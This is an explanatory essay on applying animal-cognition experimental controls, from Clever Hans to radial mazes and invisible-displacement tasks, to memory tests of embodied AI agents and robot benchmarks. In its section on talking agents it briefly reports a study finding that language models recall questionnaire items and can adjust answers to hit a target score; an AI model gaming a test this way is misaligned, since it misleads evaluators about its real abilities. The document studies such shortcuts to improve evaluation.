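# Testing what embodied AI agents remember with methods from animal cognition

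## What a memory test must establish when the subject's word is not enough

Comparative psychologists study how different species perceive, learn and remember. Animals cannot describe their memories, so for more than a century these psychologists have inferred memory from behaviour. Much of their work has gone into ruling out other reasons why an animal might do the right thing. Embodied AI agents, which perceive and act in a physical or simulated space over many steps, raise the same problem, even when they can talk.

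Suppose a household robot watches someone put a cordless drill in the left-hand cupboard of two in a utility room and close the door. The robot then works elsewhere in the house for an hour. When someone asks for the drill, the robot goes to the left-hand cupboard and brings it.

The robot may well have remembered where the drill was, but there are rival explanations, which are simpler processes that would produce the same correct behaviour without the ability under test. The cupboard door may have swung open, leaving the drill's handle in plain view. The robot may start every search on the left. It may never have noticed the drill and guessed the left-hand cupboard because it is full of tools. Or it may have opened both cupboards, and the person keeping score noted only that it brought the drill.

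### Kinds of memory, and where an agent's memory sits

An agent's observation is the data from its cameras and other sensors at a given moment. The world state is how things actually are, whether or not the agent can sense it, including where each object is and what is open, locked or switched on. When the robot returns to the utility room, it sees two closed doors, and its observation is the same whether the drill is behind the left door or the right one.

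To test memory, an experimenter therefore runs the hour twice, with the same request and the same view at the end, and changes only where the drill went at the start. If the robot's choice follows the drill over many such pairs, something must have carried the information across the hour, because the final view was the same within each pair. Most of the work in a good experiment goes into making sure the final views match.

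Psychologists also sort memory by what it holds. Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for the current task. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that drills are kept with other tools. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as someone putting this drill in that cupboard this morning. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, traces the split between episodic and semantic memory to the psychologist Endel Tulving in 1972. People who build AI agents use almost the same distinction. In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), working memory is what an agent has in context now, episodic memory is its timestamped past events, and semantic memory is its facts about the world. A robot that guesses correctly where a drill is kept is using semantic memory, but the fetching task was meant to test episodic memory.

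An agent's record of the drill can be stored in three places. The first is the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, which some designs carry forward from one step to the next. The second is the context, the input still available to the model. If the context still includes camera frames from an hour ago, the robot can in effect look again. The third is a memory store, such as notes or a database, which the agent writes to and reads from and which is separate from the model's weights and current input.

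The weights learned in training also hold information. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats them as a form of memory and contrasts them with records that people can see and edit. But if the weights stay fixed while the robot works, they cannot include where the drill was this morning. The robot could still make a good guess from what they hold about where drills usually go.

An agent's notes and the camera frames in its context fail in different ways. A note is still there after an hour, but it may be wrong, or the agent may never read it. A frame is lost once the context fills up and the oldest input drops out. An experimenter can also delete the note or the old frames and run the trial again, which nobody could do with a horse's memory.

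### What Pfungst varied

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, tell the date and name musical notes, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts investigated and found no trickery. *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained the horse's performance.

Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. He had someone show Hans cards with numerals on them, held so that nobody present could see the number, and then repeated the tests with a questioner who knew it. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 tests when the questioner didn't. To test addition, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got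 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total. If Hans had been able to read and add, his accuracy would not have depended on what the questioner knew.

Such a test is a control condition: a version of a task altered so that the ability and a rival explanation predict different results. (Another sort of control removes the need for the ability altogether, and it comes up below.)

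In a small memory test, someone told Hans a number or a day of the week while the questioner was away, and the questioner then returned and asked him for it. Hans got 2 of 10 right. One of the two was the number 3, which he tended to tap whatever the question, so even that score overstates how much he remembered.

Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer. To find out how the answer reached the horse, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. The questioner posed a problem from where Hans could hear but not see him, then stepped forward into view and repeated it. Hans answered 2 of 35 problems correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the failures.

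This control was difficult to get working. Earlier blinders had been too small, and Hans strained to see around them. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether he could see past them, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which the horse could not see, which raises the "unseen" score from 24% to just over half and makes vision look unnecessary. Von Osten thought Hans heard questions spoken inwardly, and his own experiments seemed to support this strongly. Hans got 95% of answers wrong when von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, and none wrong when he believed he had not. Pfungst repeated the experiments, got correct answers where the theory allowed none, and attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

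Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward slightly after posing a problem, to watch the hoof, and this started the tapping. When the count reached the right number, they gave a tiny involuntary jerk of the head, which stopped it. Pfungst then used this explanation to produce errors on demand. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, Hans answered 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the 14th tap, Hans answered 14. These errors are much better evidence than the failures alone, which show that Hans could not add but not what he was doing instead.

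### Morgan's Canon and its critics

Morgan's Canon, a rule older than the Hans affair, seems to cover such cases. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that one should not explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one could account for it. He objected, for example, to claims that a dog that opens a latched gate understands latches, when it could have learned to open the gate by trial and error. The rule still strongly influences the field.

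Simon Fitzpatrick argues in *Against Morgan's Canon* that the field should drop the Canon. One problem is that people mean different things by it. Some take it to require that, when the data fit both a higher and a lower explanation, we conclude that the lower one is true. But such data don't favour the lower explanation, and we could just admit that we don't know. Others take it to require only that we withhold belief from the higher explanation while a lower one remains available. That is more sensible, but it puts the whole burden of proof on the higher explanation and ignores the risk of assuming too little. Many twentieth-century psychologists made that mistake when they took it for granted that conditioning explained everything animals do.

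Defenders reply that lower processes are more widespread in nature and therefore more likely before any data are collected. This is sometimes right, and Fitzpatrick agrees that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for the fly to monitor its own mental states. But as a general argument it is close to circular, since associative learning looks so widespread partly because researchers have credited it by default whenever it could explain the behavior.

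It is also unclear what "simpler" means. Konstantinos Voudouris (2025), in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, collects nine definitions from the literature and finds that they conflict. In 2020, for example, ornithologists reported two Atlantic puffins that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks. Critics preferred to explain this as an accident, in which a bird playing with a stick tries to scratch itself with its beak and the stick gets in the way. The accident is the simpler explanation if simple processes are those common among animals, since many birds scratch themselves and few use tools. But tool use also counts as fairly simple if simple processes are those a species already has, because building a nest takes fine control and some understanding of materials.

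The ranking of processes as higher or lower is even shakier for AI. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that game-playing systems and large language models both rely on gradual, error-driven learning, which was once considered too limited for serious thought, though they use architectures that the early associationists never imagined. We can therefore infer very little about what an agent cannot do from the claim that it "merely" learned an association.

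This leaves a more modest rule, which Fitzpatrick calls Evidentialism: researchers should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether those involve higher or lower psychological processes. Looking for a simpler process is still a good way to think of rivals. Voudouris cites a survey of 220 comparative psychologists in which around half found the Canon, or the related distinction between associative and cognitive processes, useful for designing controls. Researchers then need experiments to choose between the rivals.

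In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes a long dispute about human infants that shows the method in practice. In 2007 researchers showed babies a wooden shape struggling up a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the babies mostly reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce, the babies' preference moved with it, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies split evenly. The first team's lead author objected in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. None of these tests required researchers to decide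 whether enjoying a bounce is a lower faculty than judging character.

The robot and the drill allow the same treatment, one rival at a time.

| Rival explanation | Altered trial | If the robot remembers | If the rival is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drill is visible | Latch both doors and check that the camera view is identical | It still picks the right cupboard | It drops to chance |
| The robot always starts on the left | Toss a coin for the cupboard | Its choice follows the drill | It goes left regardless |
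| It guesses from where tools belong | Put the drill among the bed linen | It goes to the linen | It goes to the tools |
| It searches until it finds the drill | Score only the first door it opens | The first door is usually right | The first door is right about half the time |

No single control is enough. A robot could pass the coin-toss trials because the door on the drill's side never quite shuts, so a test has to combine the controls.

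### Crediting too much and crediting too little

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe two errors that researchers learned to guard against when studying animals, and find both in AI. The first is the Clever Hans error of crediting a subject with an ability it lacks. Their AI example is image recognition. Neural networks that identified common objects about as accurately as people do, and sometimes more so, were mostly relying on superficial features such as texture. Their accuracy made it tempting to conclude that they recognised objects the way people do, but it collapsed when researchers altered images too slightly for a person to see the difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts an even plainer case, in which an image classifier identified horses almost perfectly because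 many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag.

The second error is to miss an ability that the subject has. Language models used to get sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999 wrong, which suggested that they could not handle quantities. Much of the difficulty came from how the numbers were split into tokens, the chunks of characters in which a model receives text. Because tokens are based on characters that often occur together, "100" may be a single token while a longer number is split in awkward places. Splitting numbers from right to left greatly improved the models' arithmetic. Voudouris and colleagues draw a parallel with dogs, which failed a standard hidden-object test because they followed the moving container instead of the reward.

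An embodied agent can fail a memory test for many more reasons unrelated to memory. The robot may know where the drill is but be unable to work the latch, or it may misunderstand the request. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this using an old distinction between competence, which is what a subject is able to do, and performance, which is what it actually does in a given trial. A single trial can neither prove nor disprove a competence. The other sort of control checks for these problems. The experimenter makes the same request but leaves the drill in full view behind a glass door with the same latch. If the robot still fails to bring the drill, we can learn nothing about its memory from its failures on the memory trials.

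The suspicion that a subject passed a test by using a shortcut also needs evidence. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) reports that very simple classifiers, trained on little more than word counts and surface measures of the text, could predict the correct answers on several of nineteen language-model benchmarks. This showed that a shortcut existed, but it was harder to tell whether the language models used it. Some did better on the questions that the classifiers could also answer, but the pattern was uneven, and the researchers call their findings inconclusive. Finding a shortcut is a reason to run another control, but it does not show that the subject used it.

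### Why a talking agent still needs behavioural tests

Many agents could tell the experimenter what they remember, and it is worth asking them. But a report such as "I saw it go into the left-hand cupboard" is also behaviour, and it has the same rival explanations as fetching the object. A model that guesses where a drill is because drills are kept with tools can give this report as easily as it can fetch the drill.

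A subject's report can be wrong even when its performance is right. Mitchell and colleagues gave grid puzzles to three AI reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for both the solution and the rule behind it. When the models got the solution right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The remaining rules were either wrong or fitted the examples but missed the idea of the puzzle. From these results, it is hard to tell whether a model used a shortcut or used the right rule and described it badly. An experimenter who has only the right answer and a fluent explanation cannot tell either.

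Language models raise a further problem that animals do not, because their training text contains detailed descriptions of the experiments researchers run on them, including the expected results (*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, 2026). *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires, and reports that the models could recall the items, understood the scoring, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Models can also recognise picture tests. In *GenPT* (2026), Google's Gemini recognised an image from the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous scenes, and gave its number in the series and a common interpretation.

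The standard remedy is to change the test. In one classic task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the subject must say what the character believes is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories so that the character was no longer misled. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but often failed the altered versions. Yet when another researcher had forty such tasks written from scratch, GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, so familiar wording cannot explain every success.

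How much a new version of a test must differ from the original is a matter of judgement. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that renaming the characters is probably not enough, but adds that people's scores on cognitive tests also depend heavily on what they have met before. It would be odd to demand more novelty when testing a machine than any human test provides. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* uses a reasonable compromise, comparing results on the textbook version with results on one that has the same structure but invented content.

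Physical tasks are partly protected from memorised answers. If a coin toss that morning decides which cupboard holds the drill, the robot cannot have learned the location from its training text. But it could have learned how such experiments usually go. In most published experiments, someone who conspicuously hides an object and then fiddles with the containers has moved it, so an agent that recognises the scene might search the second place without having tracked the object. The experimenter therefore needs some trials with the same staging in which the object stays where it was.

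## Remembering across a delay

In the drill test, the robot sees where the drill goes, loses sight of it, waits, and then chooses a cupboard. Psychologists have tested animals this way since before the First World War. Their three best-known procedures differ in what the animal has to remember during the delay and in how easily it can succeed without remembering what it saw.

### Hunter's three lights

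Hunter (1913), in *The delayed reaction in animals and children*, studied what mammals do when the cue for a response is gone before they can respond. He taught rats, dogs, raccoons and children to go to whichever of three lights was on. He then began turning the light on only briefly and making the subject wait after it went out. The subject got food if it went to where the light had been. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing would be correct one time in three on average.

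A history of raccoon research from ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, gives the longest successful delays as 25 seconds for raccoons and five minutes for dogs, with rats far behind both. But the dogs and rats succeeded only if they kept their bodies pointed at the right light throughout the delay. *Walter Samuel Hunter* (Graham, 1958) explains that a rat held a rigid posture and then moved in the direction it was facing. Raccoons could turn away and still choose correctly, so 25 seconds from a raccoon is better evidence of memory than five minutes from a dog.

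To check whether the subject remembers the correct choice only by keeping its body pointed at it, the experimenter turns the subject around during the delay. If so, accuracy should fall to chance, or one in three. Hunter later tested his infant daughter, who chose correctly at 13 to 16 months even when she had changed position during the delay.

Ruling out posture does not show what the raccoons remembered. In *A Reply to Professor Cole*, Hunter thought it was probably a bodily sensation associated with the light, which the animal could revive when choosing. If so, a raccoon might remember something about where to go without remembering how the light looked. His experiment cannot settle this, because the light and the correct response were always in the same place.

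People have also used long delays to rank species. *Comparative behavior of primates* covers delayed-reaction tests on 24 zoo primates, with delays from zero to over three minutes, and reports that ability rose from the lemur and South American monkeys to the apes. The ranking is weak because the tests included only one lemur, two South American monkeys and two apes, and individuals differed a lot.

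### Delayed matching to sample

Delayed matching to sample separates what the subject sees from where it must go. In a typical version for pigeons, a central disc lights up with the sample colour, red or green, then goes dark for some seconds. Two side discs then light up, one red and one green, and the pigeon gets grain for pecking the one that matches the sample. Guessing scores 50% on average. The experimenter randomises which side has the matching colour, so a pigeon gains nothing by leaning towards one side during the delay.

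An agent can still use its body to bridge the delay by behaving differently after each sample. In 1959 Donald Blough watched pigeons match steady and flickering lights, and noticed that some developed a different routine for each sample while they waited. These birds tended to do well at longer delays. A pigeon that bobs its head only after a flickering light doesn't need to remember the light, because it can choose according to what it is already doing.

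A pigeon might also remember the coming choice and forget the sample. Some versions of the task use an arbitrary rule, such as "after red, peck the vertical line", so the bird could remember either red or the vertical line during the delay. In 1980 Herbert Roitblat used pigeons' errors to distinguish these possibilities. He arranged the stimuli so that samples that looked alike called for choices that looked different. As the delay grew, the pigeons increasingly confused the choices that looked alike, which suggests that they were remembering what to peck. This is still memory, but it would not help a bird that was tested on something else about the sample.

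Earlier trials cause trouble too. A session may use the same two colours hundreds of times, and a pigeon that saw red a moment ago may choose red again when the sample was green. Douglas Grant showed in 1975 that pigeons were less accurate when the previous trial conflicted with the current one. Psychologists call this interference. A low score may therefore mean that the bird remembers both samples and cannot tell which came last. Experimenters can leave longer gaps between trials or use new objects every time. With new objects, though, the subject can simply pick whichever looks familiar. (Some later versions let the subject decline the test, which bears on whether it can tell that it has forgotten.)

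### The radial maze

In 1976 David Olton and Robert Samuelson tested rats in a maze with eight arms leading out from a central platform. They put food at the end of every arm and did not replace it during the trial. The rat has to remember which arms it has visited, since returning to one wastes a choice. The delay is the time since each visit, so it differs from arm to arm. The usual score is the number of different arms the rat enters in its first eight choices.

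A rat that chooses at random among eight arms has a 7/8 chance of missing a given arm on each choice, so it misses that arm on all eight choices with probability (7/8)^8, or about 0.34. It therefore visits an average of 8(1 − (7/8)^8), or about 5.25, different arms in eight choices. If it remembers only the arm it has just left and chooses randomly among the other seven, the average rises to about 5.6. Olton and Samuelson's rats averaged more than seven.

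That is far above chance, but a rat can score a perfect eight without remembering where it has been if it always takes the next arm clockwise. To detect this habit, the experimenter can let the rat into four randomly chosen arms, one at a time, shutting it in the centre between visits. The experimenter then opens all eight arms and counts how many of the rat's next four choices are new.

| What guides the rat | Eight free choices | Four choices after four forced ones | After the arms change places |
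|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | About 5.25 new arms | About 1.7 new arms | No pattern |
| Always the next arm | 8 | About 2.3, even if it knows which arm it left last | It carries on round the circle |
| Scent on the arms | Up to 8 | Up to 4 | It avoids used arms wherever they now are |
| Memory of places | Up to 8 | Up to 4 | It avoids visited places, whichever arm is now there |

Olton and Samuelson's controls suggested that the rats remembered places. The rats still chose well after the experimenters shut them in the centre or splashed the maze with aftershave to mask any scent. When the experimenters moved the arms partway through a trial, the rats went to places they had not yet visited, even along arms they had already used. In 1980 William Beatty and Robert Shavalia took rats out of the maze after four choices and found that they could accurately choose the remaining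 arms four hours later.

A robot searching eight cupboards for a drill needs the same controls. If it always works from left to right, it will open each cupboard once without keeping any record of its search. The experimenter can make the robot open four cupboards in a random order, send it out of the room, and see which cupboards it opens when it returns. The experimenter must shut the doors before the robot returns, because a door left ajar would show it where it had already looked, just as a scent trail would show an animal.

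### Unequal practice

A comparison between subjects can be unfair even when the task itself is well controlled. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares, and required the subject to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Touching the squares at random gives the right order once in 120 tries. When the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, and university students about 40%. Many people concluded that young chimpanzees have better working memory than humans.

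But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who beat it. These results undermine the claim that chimpanzees are better at this task than people, but Ayumu's score is still excellent evidence that he remembered the numerals.

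### When the cue is still in the input

Experimenters should first check whether the delay removed the cue from the AI agent's input. A robot whose context still includes the frame showing the drill is like a raccoon whose light stayed on during the delay. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* distinguishes context from memory. On that view, finding the drill in an old frame is retrieval from the input. This can still fail, since models often miss things in long inputs, but it is a different ability from keeping information that is no longer in the input.

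In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) define short-term and long-term memory for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Context length, K, is the number of past steps the agent can process at once. The cue-to-use distance is the number of steps from the end of the cue to the decision that depends on it, counting both of those steps. If this distance is no greater than K, the test measures short-term memory. If it is greater than K, the agent needs some way to carry the information forward, and the test measures long-term memory.

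Their simplest example is a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor, walks L steps, and must turn the correct way at the end, so the distance is L + 1. If the corridor is 21 steps long, the distance is 22, so an agent with a context of 22 steps can still see the cue when it turns, but an agent with a context of 14 cannot. The same maze therefore tests different abilities in the two agents.

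Testing an agent on a mix of corridor lengths can hide a complete failure to remember across the longer ones. Cherepanov and colleagues tested an agent built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in a similar corridor task. When the distance was always 22 steps, the agent succeeded with a context of 22 steps and failed with a context of 14. When the distance varied from 7 to 22 steps, it did well with either context. About half of those distances are within 14 steps. If all were equally common, an agent that always passed the short trials and guessed left or right on the others would still score about 75%.

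They also compared a transformer with a fixed window to a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. The transformer failed in corridors longer than 90 steps, while the recurrent network could handle corridors much longer than those it had trained on. But when they trained and tested both networks on 300-step corridors, the transformer scored 100% and the recurrent network 87%, and with training corridors of 600 steps or more, the recurrent network's performance collapsed. Testing only at the training length would have made the transformer look better at remembering, although it succeeded only when the cue was still in its window.

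### A simulated year

The passage of time itself affects memory much less in an agent with a memory store than in a pigeon, as results on eMEM-Bench show. *eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) introduces both this benchmark and the memory system tested on it. The system stores text descriptions of what a robot perceives, with the place and time of each, and a language model searches them to answer questions. The benchmark uses recorded tours of 20 simulated houses, so different memory systems can receive the same observations. Its 988 questions follow eight designs from research on human memory.

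| Design | What the agent must do | Questions | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related lures | Reject an object that would fit the room but was not there | 60 | 86.7 |
| Pattern separation | Say which of two similar houses held an object | 53 | 71.7 |
| Pattern completion | Recover a full memory from a partial cue | 73 | 79.5 |
| Source monitoring | Say whether it learned something from the scene description or the object detector | 70 | 78.6 |
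| Context-dependent retrieval | Answer about the place where it is now | 136 | 63.8 |
| Long-horizon interference | Recall one house after touring another | 62 | 69.4 |
| Serial position | Say when in a series of tours an object first appeared | 54 | 69.4 |
| Retention curve | Recognise objects after one hour to one year | 480 | 89.1 |

The retention questions ask whether the agent saw a given object. Rasheed and Kabtoul made half the questions about objects that were absent from the house in question but present in another, so an agent that always says yes scores 50% rather than 100%. This also let them measure false alarms as well as correct recognitions. The system recognised nearly everything it had seen, at every delay up to a year, and wrongly said yes to about 15.5% of the absent objects. These false alarms came mostly from near-synonyms such as "key chain" and "keys".

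The related-lure questions seem to have a weaker safeguard against an agent that always says yes. They mix four real objects with one lure, so such an agent would score about 80%, not far below the system's 86.7%.

The flat retention curve is also less impressive than it sounds. To simulate a year, Rasheed and Kabtoul moved a clock forward and ran the system's routines for summarising and archiving old records. This tests those routines, but a stored record doesn't fade just because the clock has moved. This design also supplies almost half the questions behind the overall score of 80.8, which falls to 76 when the eight designs are weighted equally.

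The better evidence comes from changing the memory system while keeping the language model the same. On a smaller set of questions, the full system averaged 80.7, compared with 61.6 for a plain search over stored text. The memory system clearly helped, although a second language model marked the answers.

### Robots that take notes

eMEM-Bench asks questions, whereas RoboMME requires a robot arm to act on what it remembers. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, designed 16 simulated tabletop tasks in which the same view can call for different actions depending on what happened earlier. The tasks fall into four groups: counting repeated actions, finding hidden cubes, identifying an object from an earlier cue, and copying a demonstrated movement. A narrower test could miss a weakness, as *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) warns, because an agent that remembers where objects are may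 still be unable to reconstruct a sequence of events.

Tasks that need memory usually include some steps that don't. *RoboMemArena* (2026) counts a step as dependent on memory only if removing the history would leave the right decision ambiguous, so picking up a visible cup does not count. Dai and colleagues built 14 versions of the robot model π0.5 with added memory and compared them with π0.5 running on the current view alone. The model without memory succeeded in 17.93% of episodes, and the best version with memory succeeded in 44.51%. That version samples frames evenly from the past and uses them to adjust the part of the model that chooses movements. In a small trial on physical robots, it completed 25 of 40 attempts, while the model without memory completed 4.

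In other versions, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, writes the robot a note with its next subgoal, sometimes with coordinates, as in "pick up the green cube at [63, 152]". In one task, containers covered all the cubes, and the robot then had to uncover the cube of a given colour. It succeeded 89% of the time with coordinates in its notes and 34% without them. When the containers also swapped places, the success rate with coordinates fell to 31%.

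A robot that writes down coordinates is much like a dog that points its body at a light, because after the delay it only has to follow the note. Whether this is a confound depends on the question. If the experimenter wants to know what the model's internal state can carry across a delay, the note is a confound, and the experimenter should delete it or stop the robot from writing during the delay. If the question is whether the robot as a whole will find the drill after lunch, writing a useful note and reading it later is part of the ability being tested, so the robot should keep its notes. The experimenter should still vary the final request, because a note that records only "go to the left-hand cupboard" won't help if someone asks what else was in the cupboard.

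Dai and colleagues also gave the robot correct notes taken from the simulator. With these, it uncovered the right cube about 99% of the time, whether or not the containers had swapped, so poor grasping does not explain its failures with its own notes. When the task was to insert a peg, however, it succeeded only 16% of the time even with perfect notes, so a low score on that task is very little evidence about memory.

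Unequal practice is a problem here too. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the notes with coordinates, the robot averaged 11.56% across all tasks, compared with 32.70% when a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, wrote them. Dai and colleagues had trained the small model on notes from these tasks and had only given Gemini instructions. People scored 90.5%, but they watched videos and picked the next action from a list, and a planner carried it out flawlessly. Their score shows that the videos contain enough information to solve the tasks. However, the gap between 90.5% and 44.51% reflects differences in motor control as well as memory.

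### Interference from other sessions

Most of RoboMME's tests end within a single episode, but a household robot will do many unrelated things between seeing the drill and needing it. In *RoboMME-Interference*, Rathi (2026) took the nine RoboMME tasks that begin with a separate demonstration and inserted 0, 1, 3 or 7 unrelated sessions between the demonstration and the test. Rathi tested eleven of the existing memory systems this way without retraining them, along with the version that has no memory.

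The frame-sampling system that had done best in RoboMME again did best when no unrelated sessions intervened, with a success rate of 45.3%. Its rate fell to 38.4% after one unrelated session, 30.0% after three and 19.3% after seven. It scored 18.2% with no history, so seven sessions removed almost all the benefit of having seen the demonstration. The system whose notes include coordinates started lower, at 34.2%, but fell only to 26.0%.

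This decline differs from the interference Grant found in pigeons, because Rathi drew the unrelated sessions from other kinds of task so that they would not contradict the demonstration. Crowding is a more likely cause. The frame-sampling system spreads a fixed number of samples over its whole history, and each unrelated session added 32 frames to that history, as many as the system samples in total. If the demonstration were also 32 frames long, only about four of the sampled frames would show it after seven other sessions.

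Rathi added a search step to test whether the loss was recoverable. The step divides the history wherever the scene changes sharply, finds the session containing the frame most like the robot's current view, and passes only that session to the robot. Success then stayed between 43.6% and 44.7% regardless of how many sessions intervened, so the robot could still use the demonstration once the search step had found it. The search was easy, though, because the demonstration looked like the test scene and the sessions had clean breaks between them. If a robot saw the drill put away in the morning and is asked for it in the kitchen, its current view won't resemble the session it needs to find.

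Two of the nine tasks required the robot to find a hidden cube. The search step made no difference on these tasks, because the frame-sampling system had gained nothing from the demonstration even with no sessions in between.

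## How animal experiments test whether a hidden object is still tracked

In the delay tests, whatever the subject had to find stayed where it was. Suppose instead that the robot watches someone put the drill in a bag, carry the bag behind an open cupboard door and come out with the bag empty. The robot can work out where the drill is, even though it never saw the drill go into the cupboard. This requires tracking, which means keeping an internal or written record of the world state up to date while parts of it are out of view. Psychologists first studied a more basic ability, object permanence, which means behaving as though objects continue to exist when one cannot perceive them.

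### Piaget's search tasks

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied object permanence in the 1930s by hiding toys from infants and watching where they searched. His tasks are still the standard ones for animals, usually with food in place of the toy.

In a visible displacement trial, the experimenter sets out three identical cups and moves a toy under one of them in full view. The child can then search, and succeeds if she lifts the right cup first. In a harder version, the experimenter puts the toy under one cup, takes it out and puts it under another. Infants usually start to search for fully hidden objects at around eight months, and by twelve months they can follow a toy from cup to cup.

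Between those ages, infants often make the A-not-B error. After finding a toy under cup A several times, the infant watches the experimenter hide it under cup B but still reaches for cup A. Piaget took this to mean that the infant's idea of an object was still incomplete, but most researchers now attribute it to trouble suppressing a practised reach. The error is more common after more trials at A and after a longer wait before the search. Linda Smith and Esther Thelen found that ten-month-olds could avoid it if they stood up for the B trial instead of sitting, which suggests that infants who make the error still have some memory of where the toy is.

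An invisible displacement trial adds a small container to carry the toy. The experimenter puts the toy in the container, slides the container behind one of several boxes, secretly leaves the toy there, and brings the container out to show that it is empty. Children usually start searching behind the right box at about 18 to 24 months old. Sometimes the experimenter slides the container behind two boxes in turn, and the child gets a second choice because the toy could be behind either.

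Visible displacement is a weak test of tracking because a subject can pass it using a shortcut rule, a fixed rule that succeeds on some trials without the tested ability. Here the rule is "go where you last saw the object". Subjects that follow it also pass A-not-B trials, though subjects that go where they last *found* the object fail them. The rule fails in an invisible displacement trial because the subject last saw the toy in the container, which is now plainly empty. This is why psychologists have paid so much attention to the task, but other shortcut rules can pass it.

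### How to find the toy without tracking it

Suppose a dog watches an experimenter carry out an invisible displacement using four boxes in a row. The dog could choose the correct box for any of the following reasons.

| Rival explanation | Why it can work | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The dog follows the experimenter's hand, gaze or position | She knows where the toy is and may reach, look or stand nearer to it | Hide her whole body, or have someone who does not know the location release the dog |
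| It picks the box touched last | The container often goes straight from the right box to its resting place | On some trials, have the container visit an empty box afterwards |
| It picks the box next to the container | The container often comes to rest beside the right box | Vary the resting place independently of the toy, and score near and far boxes separately |
| It smells the toy or food | The right box smells different | Put the same food out of reach in every box, or mask the scent |
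| It learns a rule during the test | Each reward strengthens whatever the dog just did | Use few trials, and check whether it succeeds from the start |

A control can also introduce a new shortcut. If the experimenter always moves the container to the correct box before an empty one, a dog can succeed every time by choosing the first box the container touched. The experimenter therefore has to vary the order.

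Averaging over all the trials can also hide a shortcut. If the container always comes to rest at one end of the row, and the toy is equally often in each of the four boxes, a dog that always picks the box nearest the container will find the toy on a quarter of the trials, as would a dog that guesses. Only breaking the results down by distance distinguishes the two, because the guessing dog is right a quarter of the time at every box, while the other dog is always right at the nearest box and always wrong elsewhere.

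Repeated trials are a particular problem because the most popular test series for animals uses progressively harder tasks over many sessions, so an animal can learn a useful rule along the way. Some researchers recommend a limit of 20 to 30 trials when testing what an animal can do spontaneously, but few studies have kept to it.

### Dogs and the empty container

For some years, dogs appeared to be among the few animals that could solve invisible displacements. In 1992 and 1993, Sylvain Gagnon and François Doré reported that dogs chose the correct box out of four more often than chance. The dogs did worse than on visible displacements, so Gagnon and Doré looked for other explanations, including smell, staring at the correct box, and simple rules about which box the container had touched. None fitted, so they concluded that dogs could infer an unseen movement to some extent.

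In 2004, Emma Collier-Baker, Joanne Davis and Thomas Suddendorf repeated the test with stricter controls. They used three boxes, sometimes hid the experimenter's head and upper body behind a curtain, and varied both the order of the container's visits and its final position. The dogs succeeded only when the container came to rest beside the right box. Their success rate also fell to about chance when the last box visited was not the right one, but the container's resting place mattered most. The dogs seemed to have been searching next to the container.

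The new set-up might itself have created this habit, because with three boxes the container sometimes stood between two of them, where it was hard to ignore. Sylvain Fiset and Valérie LeBlanc therefore went back to Gagnon and Doré's arrangement of four boxes, with the container always at one end. They tested eleven Labradors, masked smells with rose water and sounds with white noise, and excluded one dog that kept looking away. The dogs were almost perfect on visible displacements. On invisible displacements, they beat chance only when the toy was in the box nearest the container, and when they were wrong, they mostly chose that box. As with Clever Hans, these mistakes are better evidence for the shortcut than a low score would be.

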